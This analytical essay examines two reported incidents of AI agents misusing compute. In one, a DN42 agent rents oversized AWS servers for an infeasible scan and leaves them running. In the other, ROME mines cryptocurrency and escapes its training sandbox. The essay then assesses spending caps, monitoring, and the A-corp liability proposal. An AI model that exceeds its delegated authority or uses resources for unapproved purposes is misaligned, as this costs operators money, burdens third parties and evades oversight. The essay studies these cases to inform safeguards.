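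The owner agreed, and the agent submitted a plan to scan the network from five large servers with 48 virtual processors each. It had rented these servers and repeatedly reapplied its deployment template, which created duplicates. The operator noticed about a day later, when their card was charged $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work, and other accounts put the figure at $5 to $10.

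The only cap mentioned in these accounts is the key's expiry date, which limited time but not spending. At the same daily rate, a full week would have cost about $45,700. According to InfoQ, the key gave unrestricted rights to rent machines and had no spending limit, so this was overspending under delegated authority, degree 5 of the six degrees of control. Oddly, the agent had to ask before editing a registration file but not before renting five servers.

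The servers could hardly have helped with the task they were rented for. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post based on Lan Tian's account, gives the arithmetic. The agent proposed to scan a block of about 2¹²⁰ addresses every hour, at a combined 100 gigabits a second. One member estimated that scanning a single subnet of 2⁶⁴ addresses at that speed would take about a thousand years, and the block contains about 72 quadrillion subnets of that size. The estimate of $5 a month is presumably for the more sensible job of indexing the machines that actually exist. For either job, four of the five servers added nothing of value, so by the theory of metareasoning the agent should not have rented them.

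The scan could also have harmed other people. Members' connections ran at 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second, so the planned traffic was at least a hundred times what any one member could receive.

Five servers don't explain the whole bill, though. At an assumed $3 an hour each, they would have cost $360 a day, about one-eighteenth of the total. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) attributes most of the cost to the repeated deployments, which fits this estimate. However, the article also mistakes Lan Tian for the operator. Choosing five large servers was a bad allocation decision, but the repeated deployments look more like a fault that any badly written script could have.

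Other people may also have added to the bill. After the agent announced its plan, members of the network quietly agreed to waste its tokens and cloud spending. They asked it to calculate how long the scan would take and sent it through a pointless opt-out procedure.

The agent had information about the cost. It urged the volunteers to hurry because its servers were "consuming credits with each passing hour", but it left the servers running.

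The operator's account is available only in messages that other people have quoted. In the first, the operator said they had stopped the agent because it cost too much and planned to start a smaller one with a restricted key and a limit of 100 megabits a second. An email the next day asked the network's members for donations to cover the bill. Both dollar figures come from the operator, and someone asking for donations has a reason to report a large bill. One member had suspected a scam from the start. The agent's public posts are good evidence of what it planned, but the size of the bill is unverified.

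Cross also claims that the agent resisted shutdown, but the article describes an agent that kept working while strangers tried to distract it, and the operator seems to have stopped it without difficulty. Bostrom imagined a search that acquires more machines because they raise its chance of success. This agent acquired machines that couldn't improve its chances, so the case is better evidence of poor judgment about compute than of a drive to obtain it.

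### ROME and the cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (31 December 2025) describes ROME, an open-source agent model that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and use tools. During training, ROME used some of the project's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team reports that ROME also went outside the limits of its test environment in other ways.

The developers were not looking for this behavior. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared their timestamps with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started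 the steps that led to the traffic.

The developers stress that no prompt included a request for mining and that the tasks didn't require it. They call the behavior "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is rather confusing, because an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect doesn't. If mining didn't help ROME complete its tasks, "side effect" fits better, and calling it "instrumental" would require evidence of what the mining was for.

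ROME belongs at degree 6, though it is an unusual case. The processors were already there for its training, so it may have used no more compute than the developers had planned, but it used that compute for mining, which nobody had approved. It gained no extra compute for its own reasoning, and the mining took processor time away from its training.

The mining could have been a form of resource-seeking, since coins can be used to buy compute, and a system with a long enough plan might mine first and rent machines later. But the developers report no attempt to spend anything, and they don't say how often the mining happened, how much processor time it took or who received the coins. The case for resource-seeking would be much stronger with evidence that ROME had used the proceeds to rent a server, or that it mined more often when extra machines would have improved its score.

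There are other possible explanations. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many sequences of commands, and ROME could have reproduced mining commands from its training data. It could also have installed an infected package that ran someone else's mining program, without choosing to mine. The developers drew tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and an agent that installs an infected package does start the step that leads to mining, which matches the logs. The developers evidently know about this risk, because they later put malicious files into practice tasks to train the model to avoid them. They believe that ROME itself originated the behavior, and they are better placed to judge than outsiders because they compared the logs, but the published account doesn't rule out an infected package.

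Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by tightening the model's restrictions and changing its training. The headline implies more about motive than the evidence supports. ROME is good evidence that a trained agent can use compute in ways nobody asked for, and that the limits of a test environment can fail without its developers noticing at first, but it is weak evidence that AI systems seek compute in order to think better.

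### What an outside cap can settle

A compute cap works best when the system can't change it. The operating system can refuse a program more memory, and a cloud provider can refuse to start another server, regardless of what the model writes. If the cap holds, the operator knows the maximum amount of the capped resource that the system can use.

Choosing the number is harder. Across the 144 runs of coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to about 4 gigabytes, and the peaks typically lasted only a second or two. The number of tokens the model wrote had almost no correlation with peak memory (−0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1), because memory use depended on which programs the model ran.

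A run can also reach its cap without any decision to use more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 28 of 33 runs included at least three consecutive commands repeating the same test. With GLM-4.7-Flash, 108 of 111 did, and the longest streak was 56. Some repetition is reasonable, since programmers also retest after each repair. But the attempts could leave up to 502 megabytes of memory occupied, so a cap high enough for the first attempt might stop the fifth. Similar repetition may help explain the repeated deployments on DN42.

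Stopping a run at its cap wastes time, because a restarted run has to prepare its software again, and that preparation took 31–48% of the total time. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a controller that slows less important jobs before killing any. They tested it on three jobs that together needed about 1,233 megabytes of memory on a system with 1,100 available. The operating system killed one job without the controller, but all three finished with it, and the most important took only 2.8% longer. The test replayed recordings of memory use at 50 times normal speed, so it couldn't show whether a live agent would choose a smaller job after learning that memory was short.

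Some products that appear to cap spending only send alerts. AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be 24 hours old, so it may respond after the money is spent. AWS also logs server launches within minutes. If the DN42 agent spent evenly through the day, it spent about $4.50 a minute, so an alert based on this log ten minutes after the first launch would have arrived when the agent had spent about $45. Somebody would still have had to read the alert and act on it.

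The consultant Tobias Schmidt, quoted in InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive server types before giving an agent any access. This is a real cap, but a company also needs to limit the number of servers, since a thousand small ones can cost more than five large ones. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, describes a newer AWS service that checks a dollar budget before each request reaches a model. That would suit the agency with the stolen keys if every request had to go through the service, but it wouldn't have covered the DN42 agent's servers.

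The same limit can therefore work well in one case and do nothing in another:

| Limit | The DN42 agent | ROME's mining |
|---|---|---|
| Alert based on billing data | Could arrive a day late | Probably no use, because the processors were already assigned to training |
| Ban on large servers | Blocks the original five, but not many small ones | No effect |
| Dollar budget for model requests | Doesn't cover the servers | No effect |
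| Cap on total processor-hours | Stops the work when the hours run out | Can't tell mining from training |
| Network restrictions | Protect other members, but not the operator's card | Can block the mining traffic if they hold |

ROME's developers found the mining because a firewall monitored where traffic was going. A meter that counted only processor-hours would have shown a busy training server, as they expected. So an operator who cares whether compute is used for its intended purpose has to monitor what it is doing as well as how much is used.

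A cap also gives little information about how a system would behave without one. An agent that always stops at its $50 limit may be choosing well, or it may have run out of money. An evaluator could learn more by setting a generous cap and recording how much the agent leaves unspent on tasks that need very little. The DN42 agent would have done badly on that test even if a cap had kept its bill to $50.

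### Who pays when the compute belongs to the AI?

A compute cap doesn't settle who should pay for damage that an AI system does while staying within it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical request to speed up a home internet connection. The user taps "Yes", and an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in cheaper models and an outside service. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the arrangement or even how many AI agents were involved.

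They separate two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification distinguishes one AI agent from another by finding a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could influence. They think thin identification won't be enough because agents will increasingly make decisions that no person reviews.

They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate, so a contract to rent servers could be traced to the A-corp and then to its human owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. A managing AI could also give other AIs limited permissions, such as the authority to spend $200 but not to borrow.

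The A-corp would own the compute that its AIs run on. Arbel and colleagues, like Omohundro, expect AIs to want resources whatever their goals, and compute above all, since an AI can't run without it. An AI that managed an A-corp would therefore have reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, and to avoid lawsuits that would use up its resources. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money and compute, so the survivors would tend to have coherent goals. The proposal doesn't depend on whether the AIs are conscious.

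Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 in assets could gain $300 by using strangers' machines without permission, with a 10% chance that a court would make it pay $5,000. The expected penalty is $500, which is more than the gain, so the A-corp is better off leaving the machines alone. But if it owns only $1,000, it can't lose more than that, so the expected penalty falls to $100 and using the machines becomes worthwhile. The threat of losing compute therefore deters only an A-corp with enough to lose, unless the law also requires insurance or makes the owners pay the rest.

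The proposal also needs AIs that respond sensibly to costs, which Wu and colleagues' models and the DN42 agent did badly. Arbel and colleagues can answer that careless A-corps would eventually go bankrupt, but they could harm many people first. This selection would also favor A-corps that are good at keeping and acquiring compute, so a legal system that relied on their need for compute would have to remain able to penalize the richest of them.

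An A-corp would have helped DN42's volunteers mainly by giving them an identifiable owner to complain to, instead of a username. It wouldn't necessarily have kept the bill down. If the A-corp had prepaid $200 for servers and could not borrow, the money would have run out after about 45 minutes at the agent's average rate of spending, but an ordinary prepaid account would have set the same limit.
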